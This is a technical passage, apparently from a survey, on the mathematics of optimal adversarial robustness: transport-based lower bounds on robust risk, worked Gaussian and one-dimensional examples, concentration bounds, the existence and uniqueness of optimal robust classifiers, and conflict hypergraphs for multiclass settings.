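In one example, the covariance is the identity and μ has 101 coordinates, with 1.5 in the first and 0.2 in each of the other hundred. A classifier using only one weak coordinate errs on 42% of clean inputs. The hundred weak coordinates together have Euclidean length 2, so the best classifier using only them has a clean error of 2.3%, compared with 6.7% for the strong coordinate alone. The best clean classifier uses all 101 coordinates and has an error of Q(2.5), or 0.6%, because the length of μ is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5.

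An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 makes this classifier far worse than guessing. On an A example, the attacker lowers every coordinate by 0.5, so the weak coordinates average −0.3 and favor class B. With weights w = μ, the average score falls from 6.25 to 1.5 × 1 − 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = −4.5, while its standard deviation stays at 2.5. The robust risk is therefore Q(−1.8), or 96.4%.

In the optimal solution, the remainder y is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, so α* = 1 and R* = Q(1), or 15.9%. The classifier that attains it looks only at the first coordinate and errs on 6.7% of clean inputs. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

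| Budget ε | Optimal robust risk | Clean error of the optimal robust classifier | Robust risk of the best clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 21.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 96.4% |
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 6.7% | over 99.9% |

The first 0.2 of budget lowers α* from 2.5 to 1.3. After that, only one coordinate is left to attack, so another 0.2 lowers α* by just 0.2. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that extra budget has a diminishing effect, which occurs whenever the coordinates of μ differ in size.

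The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also holds for nonlinear classifiers. Any classifier with the minimum clean error must agree almost everywhere with the linear classifier that attains it, and therefore also fails on at least 96.4% of inputs at a budget of 0.5. One possible compromise is to give each weak coordinate 1% of the strong coordinate's weight, which lowers the clean error from 6.7% to 4.5% but raises the robust risk from 15.9% to 24.3%.

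The weak coordinates are useful but fragile features, and how fragile they are depends on the budget. At ε = 0.1, half of their mean difference remains, and the optimal robust classifier still uses them. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute such features to the mismatch between the norm people choose for the attacker and the geometry of the data. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar observation at about the same time.

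*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) retells an example from Tsipras and colleagues with an even steeper trade-off. The labels are +1 and −1, and one feature equals the label with probability 70% and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many remaining features is normal with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is on the order of 1/√d and d is the number of features. Each of these carries at most η² nats of information about the label, but their average can predict it almost perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η or more. So a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 2.3% accurate under attack.

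The transport argument gives the optimal risk R* for this problem. An attacker with a budget of at least η can shift all the weak features to mean zero in both classes. Only the first feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, then remains informative, and the attacker cannot disguise it with a budget below 1. R* is therefore 30% for every budget from η up to but not including 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature achieves this risk, and its clean error is also 30%.

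### Classes on a line

For two normal distributions on a line with the same variance σ² and means a distance D apart, the Gaussian formula becomes R* = Q((D/2 − ε)/σ) for ε < D/2. The optimal boundary stays at the midpoint between the means until the budget ε reaches D/2, where a constant classifier becomes optimal. Beyond that, the midpoint rule errs on more than half of the examples. Pydi and Jog point out that the optimal classifier can change abruptly like this even though the optimal risk changes smoothly with the budget.

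For two distributions with densities on a line, a constant answer is optimal, with R* = 1/2, exactly when their quantile functions (which return values such as the median and the 90th percentile) never differ by more than 2ε. The quantiles of two normal distributions with equal variances all differ by D. If the variances differ, the gap between the quantiles grows without limit in the tails, so at every budget some non-constant classifier beats guessing.

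Suppose both classes have mean 0, but one has standard deviation 1 and the other 2. The best classifier assigns inputs beyond some distance m from zero to the wide class and the rest to the narrow one. Under attack, it loses the wide examples within m + ε of zero and the narrow examples beyond m − ε. Moving the boundary outwards by a small step loses wide examples near m + ε and saves narrow ones near m − ε, so at the optimum the two densities balance:

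wide density at m + ε = narrow density at m − ε

Without an attack, the boundary m is 1.36 and the error is 33.9%. A budget of 0.5 raises m to 2.35 and R* to 45.5%, and a budget of 1 raises them to 3.57 and 49.4%. The boundary moves by about twice the budget, well into the tail of the narrow class.

The matching coupling divides the line into five regions. Near zero, where the wide density is lower, it leaves all the wide mass in place and pairs it with narrow mass. In the two tails, it moves the narrow mass beyond m − ε outwards by 2ε, where it fits under the wide density because the wide class has the heavier tail. In the two regions between, it moves wide mass inwards onto an equal amount of narrow mass, in order from left to right, and no point moves more than 2ε. The pairs in conflict then account for all the wide mass within m + ε of zero and all the narrow mass beyond m − ε, which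 is exactly the mass that the classifier misclassifies under attack. The same construction works if the means also differ, with a separate balance equation for each of the two boundary points.

Uniform classes have an even simpler solution. If class A is uniform on an interval I and class B is uniform on an interval J at least as long, the best classifier labels points within ε of I as A and all other points as B. Every A example is then safe from attack, while the B examples within 2ε of I are vulnerable, so R* is half the share of class B in that region. With I = [−1, 1] and J = [−3, 3], the decision boundaries are at ±(1 + ε), and R* rises from 1/6 without an attack to 1/3 at ε = 0.5 and 1/2 at ε = 1. The coupling leaves the B mass inside I in place and moves the B mass just outside I inwards, onto A mass near the ends of I.

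With triangular densities, the budget can also change the number of boundary points. Let class A have a triangular density on [−1, 1] with its peak at 0, and let class B have one on [−2, 4] with its peak at 1. Without an attack, the best classifier answers A between −0.875 and 0.7, and the error is 0.19. As the budget grows, both boundary points move outwards. At ε = 0.5 the left one reaches −1.5. The attacker can then push every B example left of it, even one at −2, into the region labelled A, so a separate B region on the left does not reduce the error. From this budget on, a single threshold is optimal. At ε = 0.5 this threshold is 1.25 and R* is 0.375.

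### Why average distances give weak bounds

The one-dimensional examples also show why bounds based on the ordinary Wasserstein distance W_p are often too loose. For the normal distributions N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the optimal plan under W_p shifts every point by 1. Pydi and Jog note that this plan is useless for the adversarial cost at ε = 0.1, because every pair is more than 0.2 apart and therefore has cost 1. The optimal plan for the adversarial cost moves as much mass as possible by 0.2 and matches the rest arbitrarily. Its cost is 0.31, which gives R* = 34.5%.

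W_p equals 1 here for every p, so the bound from W_p is negative until ε reaches 0.5, by which point R* is already 1/2. Whenever one class is a shifted copy of the other, in any number of dimensions, the Wasserstein bound becomes positive only when no classifier can do better than chance.

In his 2020 paper, Dohmatob derives explicit bounds that need even less information. Let a(t) be an upper limit on the probability that an example lies farther than t from the centre of its class, and let D be the distance between the two centres. By the triangle inequality, two examples can be more than ε apart only if at least one of them is more than (ε − D)/2 from its centre. It follows that for ε ≥ D

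R*(ε) ≥ 1/2 − a((ε − D)/2)

This holds for every coupling, so applying it requires a bound on the tails but not a search for a good coupling. Dohmatob has a variant that uses moments instead. The drawback is again that the bound becomes nontrivial only at large ε. For Gaussians with the same covariance, R* has already reached 1/2 at ε = D/2, but the formula gives no information until ε is larger than D. The bound is more useful when the classes have different or unknown shapes.

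### Bounds from concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not too small, a property called concentration of measure. Bounds that start from a classifier's ordinary test error apply this property to the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) and a paper by Dohmatob from the same year bound adversarial risk this way.

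Dohmatob's version rests on a property of a single class. Its distribution P must satisfy

W_2(P′, P) ≤ σ √(2 KL(P′‖P))

for every other distribution P′ with a density relative to P, where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far P′ departs from P. Gaussians with covariance σ²I have this property, and so do uniform distributions on spheres, with a suitable σ.

The argument is short. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong on this class, and S the set of inputs farther than ε from E, where it is safe. Restricting P to E gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/P(E)), and restricting it to S gives one with ln(1/P(S)). Any plan that moves the first onto the second has to carry all the mass at least ε. By the triangle inequality for W_2,

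ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/P(E))) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(S)))

The first term on the right is the critical budget ε_c. For any larger budget ε, solving for P(S) shows that the robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − ε_c)²/2σ²).

With σ = 1 and a clean error of 1%, ε_c is about 3.03. In 1,000 dimensions, two random examples from such a Gaussian class are about 45 apart, so a perturbation of size ε_c is small by comparison. At a budget of 5, the robust accuracy on the class is at most 14.5%.

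Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ in which the critical budget is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension. The example with 101 coordinates shows that this version doesn't hold in general. The classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a clean error of 6.7%, so the stated critical budget would be 0.23. Yet at a budget of 0.5, the attacker fools this classifier on only 15.9% of examples. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 3 may have to go entirely into one coordinate, in which case its ℓ∞ size is also 3.

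Concentration shows that a misclassified input is nearby but doesn't give an attacker a way to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time whenever the error probability is at least one over a polynomial in the dimension.

Unlike the transport bound, a concentration bound gives no lower bound on the adversarial risk of a classifier that makes no errors on clean data. Bhagoji and colleagues also stress that their bound applies at every budget and to far more distributions, while concentration bounds become informative only above a critical budget.

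A concentration bound can reveal a weakness that R* does not reflect. Suppose two Gaussian classes with identity covariance have means 20 apart in ℓ2. At a budget of 5, R* is Q(5), less than one in a million. But a classifier that misclassifies 1% of a class without an attack misclassifies at least 85% of it under attack. This vulnerability comes from the classifier's clean errors, and a better classifier would not have it. The concentration bound limits every classifier only when the classes overlap, because the Bayes error is then positive and no classifier can have a lower clean error.

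### What solvable models miss about images

The Gaussian formula is exact for Gaussians, but inserting the means and covariances of two image classes into it need not give a lower bound for those images, because means and covariances do not determine how much of the two classes is in conflict. For example, in one dimension, let class A consist of two equally likely points, 0.5 and 2.5, and class B of −0.5 and −2.5. Each class has variance 1, and the means are 1.5 and −1.5. For Gaussians with these means and variances, R* is 13.6% at a budget of 0.4 and 15.9% at a budget of 0.5. For the four points, R* is 0 at a budget of 0.4 and 25% at a budget of 0.5.

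The optimality of linear classifiers and the size of the trade-off are also properties of the Gaussian model. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so some examples conflict at every budget. If all examples of different classes in an image distribution are more than 2ε apart, one classifier can be perfect on both clean and attacked inputs, and there is no trade-off at budget ε. The solved cases prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable and that a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Whether a network's errors on images have the same cause depends on the distances between the images.

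## What an optimal robust classifier looks like

The solution to the dual of the transport problem contains an optimal classifier, so there is no need to guess one first, as was necessary in the cases solved by hand. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, show how to extract it for any number of classes.

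### From potentials to a classifier

The dual problem gives every example x of class i a potential g_i(x) and maximises the average potential over the data. No potential may exceed 1. If the attacker can move examples of several classes to a common point, their potentials must sum to at most 1. The largest possible average is 1 − R*. For two classes, the potentials follow from the haulier's prices f and g, with g_A = 1 − f and g_B = g.

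The classifier that belongs to an optimal set of potentials is

f_i(x′) = max(−g_i^c(x′), 0)

where f_i(x′) is the probability it gives to class i at x′, and g_i^c is the c-transform of g_i:

g_i^c(x′) = inf of [c(x, x′) − g_i(x)] over all inputs x of class i

Here c(x, x′) is the attacker's cost of moving an example from x to x′, which is 0 if x′ lies in N(x) and infinite otherwise. The transport cost in the earlier sections compares two examples instead. The infinite cost rules out every x that the attacker cannot move to x′, so f_i(x′) is the largest potential among the class i examples that the attacker can move there, or 0 if there are none.

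For an example x of class i, this classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least g_i(x) at every point of N(x), because x itself is included in the maximum there. Its robust risk is therefore at most 1 minus the average potential, which is R*. The probabilities at x′ never add up to more than 1, since the examples that supply the maxima can all be perturbed to x′. If they add up to less, the remainder can be assigned to any class without raising the risk.

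In the first example of a conflict, class A was at 0 and 4, class B at 5 and 9, and the budget was 1. Only 4 and 5 are in conflict. The potentials at 0 and 9 are therefore 1, and those at 4 and 5 are t and 1 − t for any t between 0 and 1. The average is 3/4, which gives R* = 1/4 again. The formula yields:

| Input x′ | Examples in reach | f_A | f_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | A at 0 | 1 | 0 |
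| 3 to just below 4 | A at 4 | t | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | A at 4, B at 5 | t | 1 − t |
| just above 5 to 6 | B at 5 | 0 | 1 − t |
| 8 to 10 | B at 9 | 0 | 1 |
| elsewhere | none | 0 | 0 |

With t = 1, the classifier labels the A example at 4 correctly under every allowed perturbation, but not the B example at 5. With t = 0 it does the reverse, and values in between give soft classifiers with the same robust risk.

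### When the worst case has no probability

The formula always gives a measurable classifier for a finite dataset, but it may not for a continuous distribution, where even the robust risk of a given classifier can be undefined. An attacker can get an A example misclassified if it lies within ε of the region labelled B. The points within ε of that region form a union of balls, one around each point of the region. Probability theory normally works with Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements, but this union may be uncountable. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that for every positive ε there is a Borel set whose expansion by closed balls of radius ε is not Borel.

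The problem disappears if the attacker must stay strictly within the budget, because any union of open balls is open. For closed balls, Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set is always an analytic set, which is a continuous image of a Borel set. Every probability distribution extends uniquely to analytic sets, so the robust risk of any Borel classifier is well defined.

Researchers have also avoided the difficulty by defining the attacker differently, but it was unclear whether their definitions agreed. In the usual definition, the attacker picks the worst point of each closed ball. For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the other definitions compare with it as follows.

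| Alternative definition | Agrees with the usual one when |
|---|---|
| The attacker chooses a measurable map for each class that moves no point by more than ε | the decision region is Borel |
| The attacker replaces each class distribution by one within W∞ distance ε | the decision region is Borel, or Lebesgue measurable in ℝ^d |
| An example counts as an error if its distance to the wrong region is at most ε | both classes have densities on ℝ^d |

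The last definition can overstate the risk when classes have point masses. Suppose an example of class A sits at 0 and the classifier answers B only beyond ε. The attacker can move the example only as far as ε, where the classifier still answers A. But the example's distance to the region labelled B is exactly ε, so the definition counts an error. When the classes have densities, this makes no difference, because the points at distance exactly ε from a region have zero volume.

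### Does a best classifier exist?

R* is an infimum, so there may be no classifier that attains it. Without an attack, the best classifier gives each input its most likely label, but there is no such pointwise rule under attack, because the loss on an example depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout its neighbourhood.

Bhagoji and colleagues constructed an optimal classifier for two equally likely classes from chains of conflicting inputs, but the construction reveals little about the classifier's shape. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove that an optimal classifier exists for two classes in ℝ^d with any frequencies, provided that the attacker is limited by a ball in some norm and at least one class has a density. Their proof starts with a sequence of decision regions whose robust risks approach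 R*. These regions may have no limit, for example if they consist of ever finer stripes. Expanding them by ε removes this detail, and some subsequence of the expanded regions converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume. A limit of the original regions along this subsequence then has robust risk R*.

The density assumption is a correction to the version that Awasthi and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2021, which lacked it and had two errors in its theorem statements. Ryan Murray traced one of the errors to a definition. The extended version fixes both and also covers norms that the original left out.

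*On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that an optimal robust classifier exists for any number of classes. The theorem requires bounded sets in the input space to have compact closure, as in ℝ^d, but assumes nothing about the data distribution. It provides a Borel measurable soft classifier and an attacked distribution that form a saddle point, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the attacker's cost is continuous or the data are finite, the classifier comes from the dual potentials. A fixed budget makes the cost jump from 0 to infinity, so the paper approximates this cost by continuous ones and shows that the classifiers stay Borel measurable in the limit. It obtains optimal classifiers for both open and closed balls. Even for two classes, this improved on earlier results, which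 guaranteed only a classifier that is measurable in a weaker sense.

### Regions made of balls

An A example is safe only if the entire closed ball of radius ε around it lies in the region labelled A. If a point in this region lies in no ball that the region fully contains, relabelling the point B makes no A example unsafe, so it cannot raise the robust risk. Awasthi and colleagues use this argument to show that, under the conditions of their theorem, some optimal classifier has an A region that is a union of such balls. Another optimal classifier has a B region of this form. The theorem does not guarantee that a single classifier has both properties.

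Such a region has no part narrower than 2ε. If the attacker uses the ℓ2 distance, the region also has no sharp outward corners. For example, with a budget of 1, rounding the corners of a 4-by-4 square region in the plane removes a total area of 4 − π, or about 0.86, without exposing any more A examples. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the balls are squares, so the same region can keep its corners. How smooth the boundary can be made therefore depends on both the attacker's norm and the budget.

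Even with this property, points within ε of the boundary remain vulnerable, and every classifier that uses both labels on ℝ^d has such points.

### The boundary as a cost

The robust risk of a two-class classifier has two parts. Some examples are wrong without an attack, and others are right but lie within ε of the opposite region:

R(h, ε) = R(h, 0) + mass of correctly classified examples within ε of the boundary

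Bungert, García Trillos and Murray describe the second part as ε times a perimeter of the decision region. The perimeter is nonlocal, because it depends on the data in a whole strip around the boundary and not only on the boundary itself. If the boundary is smooth, the data have a continuous density ρ and the attacker uses the ℓ2 distance, the strip has a width of ε on each side, and for small budgets

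R(h, ε) ≈ R(h, 0) + ε × (integral of ρ along the boundary)

In the example with points at 0, 4, 5 and 9, a boundary at 4.5 has no ordinary error, but half of the data lies in its strip, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. A boundary just above 5 misclassifies a quarter of the data but has no correctly classified examples in its strip, so its adversarial risk is 1/4. The optimal classifier therefore has some ordinary error.

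The perimeter term favours short boundaries that pass through regions where data is sparse. It resembles the penalties that statisticians add to a risk to keep a solution simple, except that the attacker's budget sets its weight. García Trillos and colleagues develop a similar connection for more than two classes. They replace the perimeter with the total variation of a soft classifier, which measures how much its probabilities change across the input space.

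### How the boundary moves with the budget

Suppose that on a line the classifier answers A to the left of a boundary b and B to the right, and let p_A and p_B be the class densities weighted by frequency. The balance equation that fixed the boundaries for two normal distributions of unequal width then reads

p_A(b − ε) = p_B(b + ε)

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) reports that earlier work established conditions of this kind for regions made of separate intervals when the densities are continuous. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, because a maximum of the risk can also satisfy them.

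García Trillos and Murray used such conditions to follow the boundary from its position without an attack. Differentiating the balance equation with respect to ε gives its initial speed:

db/dε = (p_A′ + p_B′) / (p_A′ − p_B′) at ε = 0

where p_A′ and p_B′ are the slopes of the two densities at b. The denominator is negative at a proper minimum, because class A must become rarer relative to class B towards the right. The boundary therefore moves in the direction in which the total density falls, as the perimeter term suggests. It stays still when the two slopes cancel, which is why the midpoint between two normal distributions of equal width remains optimal at small budgets.

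For normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the formula gives the boundary at 1.36 an initial outward speed of 5/3 units per unit of budget. In the plane, the boundary between the corresponding round Gaussian classes is a circle. The slopes of the densities again contribute 5/3, but a larger circle has a longer boundary, which lowers the initial speed to 0.95. At a budget of 0.5, the radius of the best circle has grown from 1.92 to 2.59.

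Following the boundary in this way works only for small budgets, because an equation for gradual motion cannot predict sudden changes, such as the disappearance of a boundary point in the triangular example or the jump to a constant answer for normal distributions of equal width.

### Continuous solutions

A hard classifier that uses both labels has to jump from one to the other at its boundary, but a soft classifier's output can change gradually. Whether a classifier that changes gradually can be optimal depends on the attacker and the data.

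*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that optimal classifiers tend to inherit the regularity of the attacker's cost function. Suppose the attacker may move an example any distance d with a penalty of d/τ, where τ is a positive constant. Then −g_i^c(x′) is the largest value of g_i(x) − d(x, x′)/τ over all x of class i. It changes by at most d/τ between inputs a distance d apart, so the probabilities f_i are continuous, and so is the optimal classifier for the cross-entropy loss.

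With a fixed budget, a continuous optimal classifier may exist but is not guaranteed. One does exist when there are two classes and finitely many examples. For any optimal hard classifier, the balls around the A examples it protects cannot touch the balls around the protected B examples, so the probability of A can fall gradually from 1 to 0 in the gap between them. Two normal distributions of equual width have no such gap. At budgets below half the distance between their means, the midpoint is the only boundary position that satisfies the balance equation. A continuous soft classifier would have different boundaries at different thresholds, and by the threshold argument almost all of them would have to be optimal. A network's class probabilities are continuous functions of the input, so on this distribution their robust risk can approach R* but not equal it, although the hard classifier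 that picks the more probable label can attain it.

### In what sense the classifier is unique

An optimal classifier is not strictly unique if there are inputs that no attacked example can reach, because its labels there don't affect the risk. In the example on the line, these are the inputs between 1 and 3, between 6 and 8, below −1 and above 10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* notes that this freedom remains even for losses such as cross-entropy, whose strict convexity would normally force a unique solution. Labels can also be free at inputs the attacker can reach. If an attack can already make the classifier mislabel the B example at 5, the classifier may use either label between 5 and 6, since no other example can reach those inputs.

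Frank distinguishes this harmless freedom from a real choice between classifiers in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. Two optimal classifiers with A regions U and V are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains the overlap of U and V, and lies within their union, is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense. The overlap and the union are always optimal, so only the regions strictly between them need checking.

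On the line, a classifier that assigns A up to 5 is equivalent to one that assigns A up to 7, because the labels between 5 and 7 do not matter. Both misclassify the B example at 5. A classifier that assigns A only below 4 is also optimal, but it is not equivalent to them, and it misclassifies the A example at 4 instead. A classifier with its boundary at 4.5 has twice the minimum risk.

Kim and Kwon, in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), give conditions under which the potentials are unique, which they need for their central limit theorems. There must be two classes, each with a density and a connected support. The attacker's cost must be a symmetric, continuous and strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than linearly, and it must satisfy a technical condition on its shape. The main example is (d/ε)^p, with d the Euclidean distance and p > 1. If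 the optimal plan leaves some mass of either class unmatched, the potentials are unique for almost all examples, and so is the robust classifier. If the plan matches everything, the potentials are not unique, because one can add a constant to one and subtract it from the other. For example, if the two classes are identical, every constant guess is optimal, whatever probability it gives to each class. The optimal attack is unique in both cases, and for any number of classes.

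The theorem does not cover attackers with a fixed budget, including the two that researchers most often study on images, which have an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget. The cost for a fixed budget is 0 up to ε and infinite beyond it. As p grows, (d/ε)^p approaches this cost, but uniqueness can be lost in the limit. The theorem also does not cover powers of the ℓ∞ distance. They are not strictly convex, because changing a pixel that is not the most altered one can leave the distance the same.

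### Why training may not find it

These theorems all concern the set of all measurable classifiers, and none gives a procedure for training a network. The formula for f_i produces a classifier from a dataset, but only within ε of the dataset's examples. It assigns probability 0 to every class for a new image farther away, so it does not determine that image's label.

Networks learn by minimising a convex substitute for the 0-1 loss, and under attack this can fail even with unlimited data and an unrestricted network. On the line, let the classifier compute a score s(x) and answer A when the score is positive. The loss is φ(s) on an A example and φ(−s) on a B example, where φ is convex and decreasing, as with the logistic loss. The attacker can move the examples at 4 and 5 to the same point anywhere between them, so their combined loss is at least φ(s) + φ(−s), which is never below 2φ(0). Suppose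 the score is a small positive number δ at 4.2, −δ at 4.8, and between −δ and δ on the rest of the interval from 3 to 6. The combined loss is then 2φ(−δ), which approaches the minimum as δ shrinks. But the attacker can move the A example to 4.8 and the B example to 4.2, where the classifier gets both wrong. The robust error therefore stays at 1/2, twice the optimal value, while the training loss approaches its minimum.

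This happens because there are two inequivalent optimal classifiers, and minimizing the convex loss produces a tie between them. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that for two classes, under an assumption on the data distribution, driving a convex loss under attack to its minimum also drives the robust error to R* if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The question is open for more than two classes.

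## More than two classes, and losses other than the error rate

The list of conflicting pairs determines the optimal robust risk R* when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. Suppose three equally likely examples, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of at least 0.5 can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but needs a budget of at least 1/√3, or about 0.577, to move all three to the centre. The conflicting pairs are therefore the same at budgets of 0.55 and 0.6, but R* for soft classifiers rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The two-class bounds do not reflect this increase, because they are 1/2 for every pair of classes at both budgets.

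### The conflict hypergraph and its linear program

Dai and colleagues record the larger conflicts in a conflict hypergraph, whose vertices are the examples. A hyperedge is any set of examples, no two from the same class, whose neighbourhoods all share a common point. Each single example is also a hyperedge, as is every non-empty subset of a hyperedge. For an ℓ2 attacker, a set of examples from different classes is a hyperedge exactly when some ball of radius ε contains all of them.

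For an ℓ∞ attacker, pairwise conflicts determine the larger ones. The neighbourhoods are boxes, so each one is an interval in every coordinate. If every pair of these intervals overlaps, they all share a value. Taking a shared value in each coordinate gives an input that the attacker can reach from all the examples. Three examples that conflict in pairs under ℓ∞ therefore always form a hyperedge of three.

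Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the lowest probability that a soft classifier gives to the correct class anywhere in v's neighbourhood. The classifier's robust risk is 1 minus the sum of all p_v q_v, and the best classifier solves a linear program:

1 − R*(ε) = max of Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every v and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e

The constraints are necessary because the members of a hyperedge share a reachable point, where the probabilities of their classes add up to at most 1. They are also sufficient. The numbers q_v are the potentials g_i(x) of the previous section, and that section's formula for f_i turns any q that satisfies the constraints into a classifier.

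At a budget of 0.55, the triangle has three binding constraints: q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Adding them gives q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 3/2, with equality when each term is 1/2, so the best classifier is right with probability 1/2. At a budget of 0.6, the constraint q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 also applies, which lowers this probability to 1/3.

If the three examples have unequal probabilities, R* is 1 − max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) when they conflict only in pairs and 1 − max(p_u, p_v, p_w) when all three conflict together. (Dai and colleagues print the two maxima as losses, but they are accuracies.) The three-way conflict therefore changes R* only if each example has probability below 1/2.

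### The attacker's side of the program

The dual of the linear program assigns an amount z_e to every hyperedge:

1 − R*(ε) = min of Σ z_e, subject to z_e ≥ 0 for every e and Σ_{e containing v} z_e ≥ p_v for every example v

Dai and colleagues construct an attack from its solution. For each hyperedge e, the attacker picks one point that all its members can reach and moves at most z_e of each member's mass there. The constraint ensures that these limits are large enough for all of every example's mass to be moved. Since no class contributes more than z_e at the chosen point, a classifier can be right on at most z_e of the mass there, whatever probabilities it assigns. Its total accuracy is therefore at most Σ z_e, so the attack forces an error of at least R* on every classifier, as the midpoint attack does for two classes.

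At a budget of 0.55, the optimal solution sets z_e = 1/6 for each of the three pairs, and the attacker sends every example to one of its two nearest midpoints, with probability 1/2 each. At a budget of 0.6, the optimal solution sets z_e = 1/3 for the hyperedge of all three examples, and the attacker sends every example to the centre.

Some optimal dual solutions assign an example v more weight than its probability. By complementary slackness, a standard property of linear programs, every optimal classifier then has q_v = 0. For example, if u, v and w have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and conflict only in pairs, every optimal classifier has q_v = q_w = 0.

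### What randomisation is worth

For a hard classifier, every q_v is 0 or 1. If no two conflicting examples both have the value 1, the constraints for larger hyperedges also hold. The examples that a hard classifier gets right under attack therefore form an independent set of the conflict graph, meaning a set of vertices with no edges between them. In the triangle, such a set has at most one member, so the best hard classifier has a robust risk of 2/3 at both budgets. The best soft classifier has a robust risk of 1/2 at a budget of 0.55.

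With two classes, soft and hard classifiers have the same optimal risk because a bipartite graph has no odd cycles, so the linear program has an optimal solution of zeros and ones. The triangle is the shortest odd cycle. If five equally likely examples from three classes conflict in a cycle, R* is 1/2 for soft classifiers and 3/5 for hard ones. Finding the best hard classifier for three or more classes means finding an independent set of maximum weight, which is NP-hard in general graphs. The linear program avoids this difficulty but may have a vast number of constraints, so for image data researchers often keep only the small hyperedges.

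The difference between hard and soft classifiers can grow with the number of classes. Suppose there are ten equally likely examples, one per class, with each pair at ℓ2 distance 1. Any m of them have a common reachable point if the budget is at least √((m − 1)/(2m)). If the largest conflicts have m members, the best soft classifier has q_v = 1/m for every example.

| Budget ε | Largest conflicts | R*, soft classifiers | R*, hard classifiers |
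|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | 2 examples | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| 0.577 to 0.612 | 3 examples | 2/3 | 9/10 |
| 0.612 to 0.632 | 4 examples | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| 0.671 and above | 10 examples | 9/10 | 9/10 |

A soft classifier has this advantage only if the attacker cannot foresee the label. In the triangle, it picks one of the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two neighbourhoods overlap. An attacker who knows the choice in advance is in effect attacking a hard classifier and can force an error of at least 2/3. An attacker who can submit the same altered input repeatedly, with a new random choice each time, will eventually get the wrong label.

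For hard classifiers, it also matters whether the attacker chooses the attack before or after seeing the classifier. Against the attack that sends each example to a random midpoint, a hard classifier can be right half the time by predicting u's class between u and v, v's class between v and w, and w's class between w and u. But an attacker who knows this classifier can move every example to the midpoint where the classifier mislabels it, so the robust risk is 1.

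Dai and colleagues observed a benefit from soft classifiers on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin, and compared the linear program's optimum with the better of two hard rules, which were a three-way division of the plane and a constant answer. The better hard rule matched the optimum up to a budget of about 2.5 when the variance was 0.05, and about 2.3 when it was 0.5. At larger budgets, the optimum was lower. Three evenly spaced means at this distance conflict in pairs from a budget of 2.6 and all together only from 3, so, based on the triangle, one would expect randomising to start helping at roughly these budgets.

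### The barycentre and multimarginal forms

For continuous distributions, García Trillos and colleagues start from the attacker's choice. Let μ_i be the distribution of class i scaled by its frequency, and suppose that the attacker moves it to μ̃_i. At each input, the best classifier picks the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is therefore the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every μ̃_i everywhere. The attacker tries to make this mass as small as possible:

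1 − R*(ε) = inf of λ(X), subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i

Here X is the input space, and the attacker may choose any μ̃_i within the budget. If the attacker is penalized for moving examples instead of being held to a fixed limit, the total transport cost from each μ_i to μ̃_i is added to λ(X).

García Trillos and colleagues describe this as a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is the distribution that minimises the total cost of transporting all of them to it. Here, each class only has to fit under λ, and the mass of λ is part of the cost. In the triangle, the optimal λ has mass 1/6 at each midpoint when the budget is 0.55, and mass 1/3 at the centre when it is 0.6. For two equally likely classes, the smallest λ has mass (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the attacked classes. Minimising this mass over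 the allowed attacks gives (1 + C)/2, which agrees with the two-class theorem.

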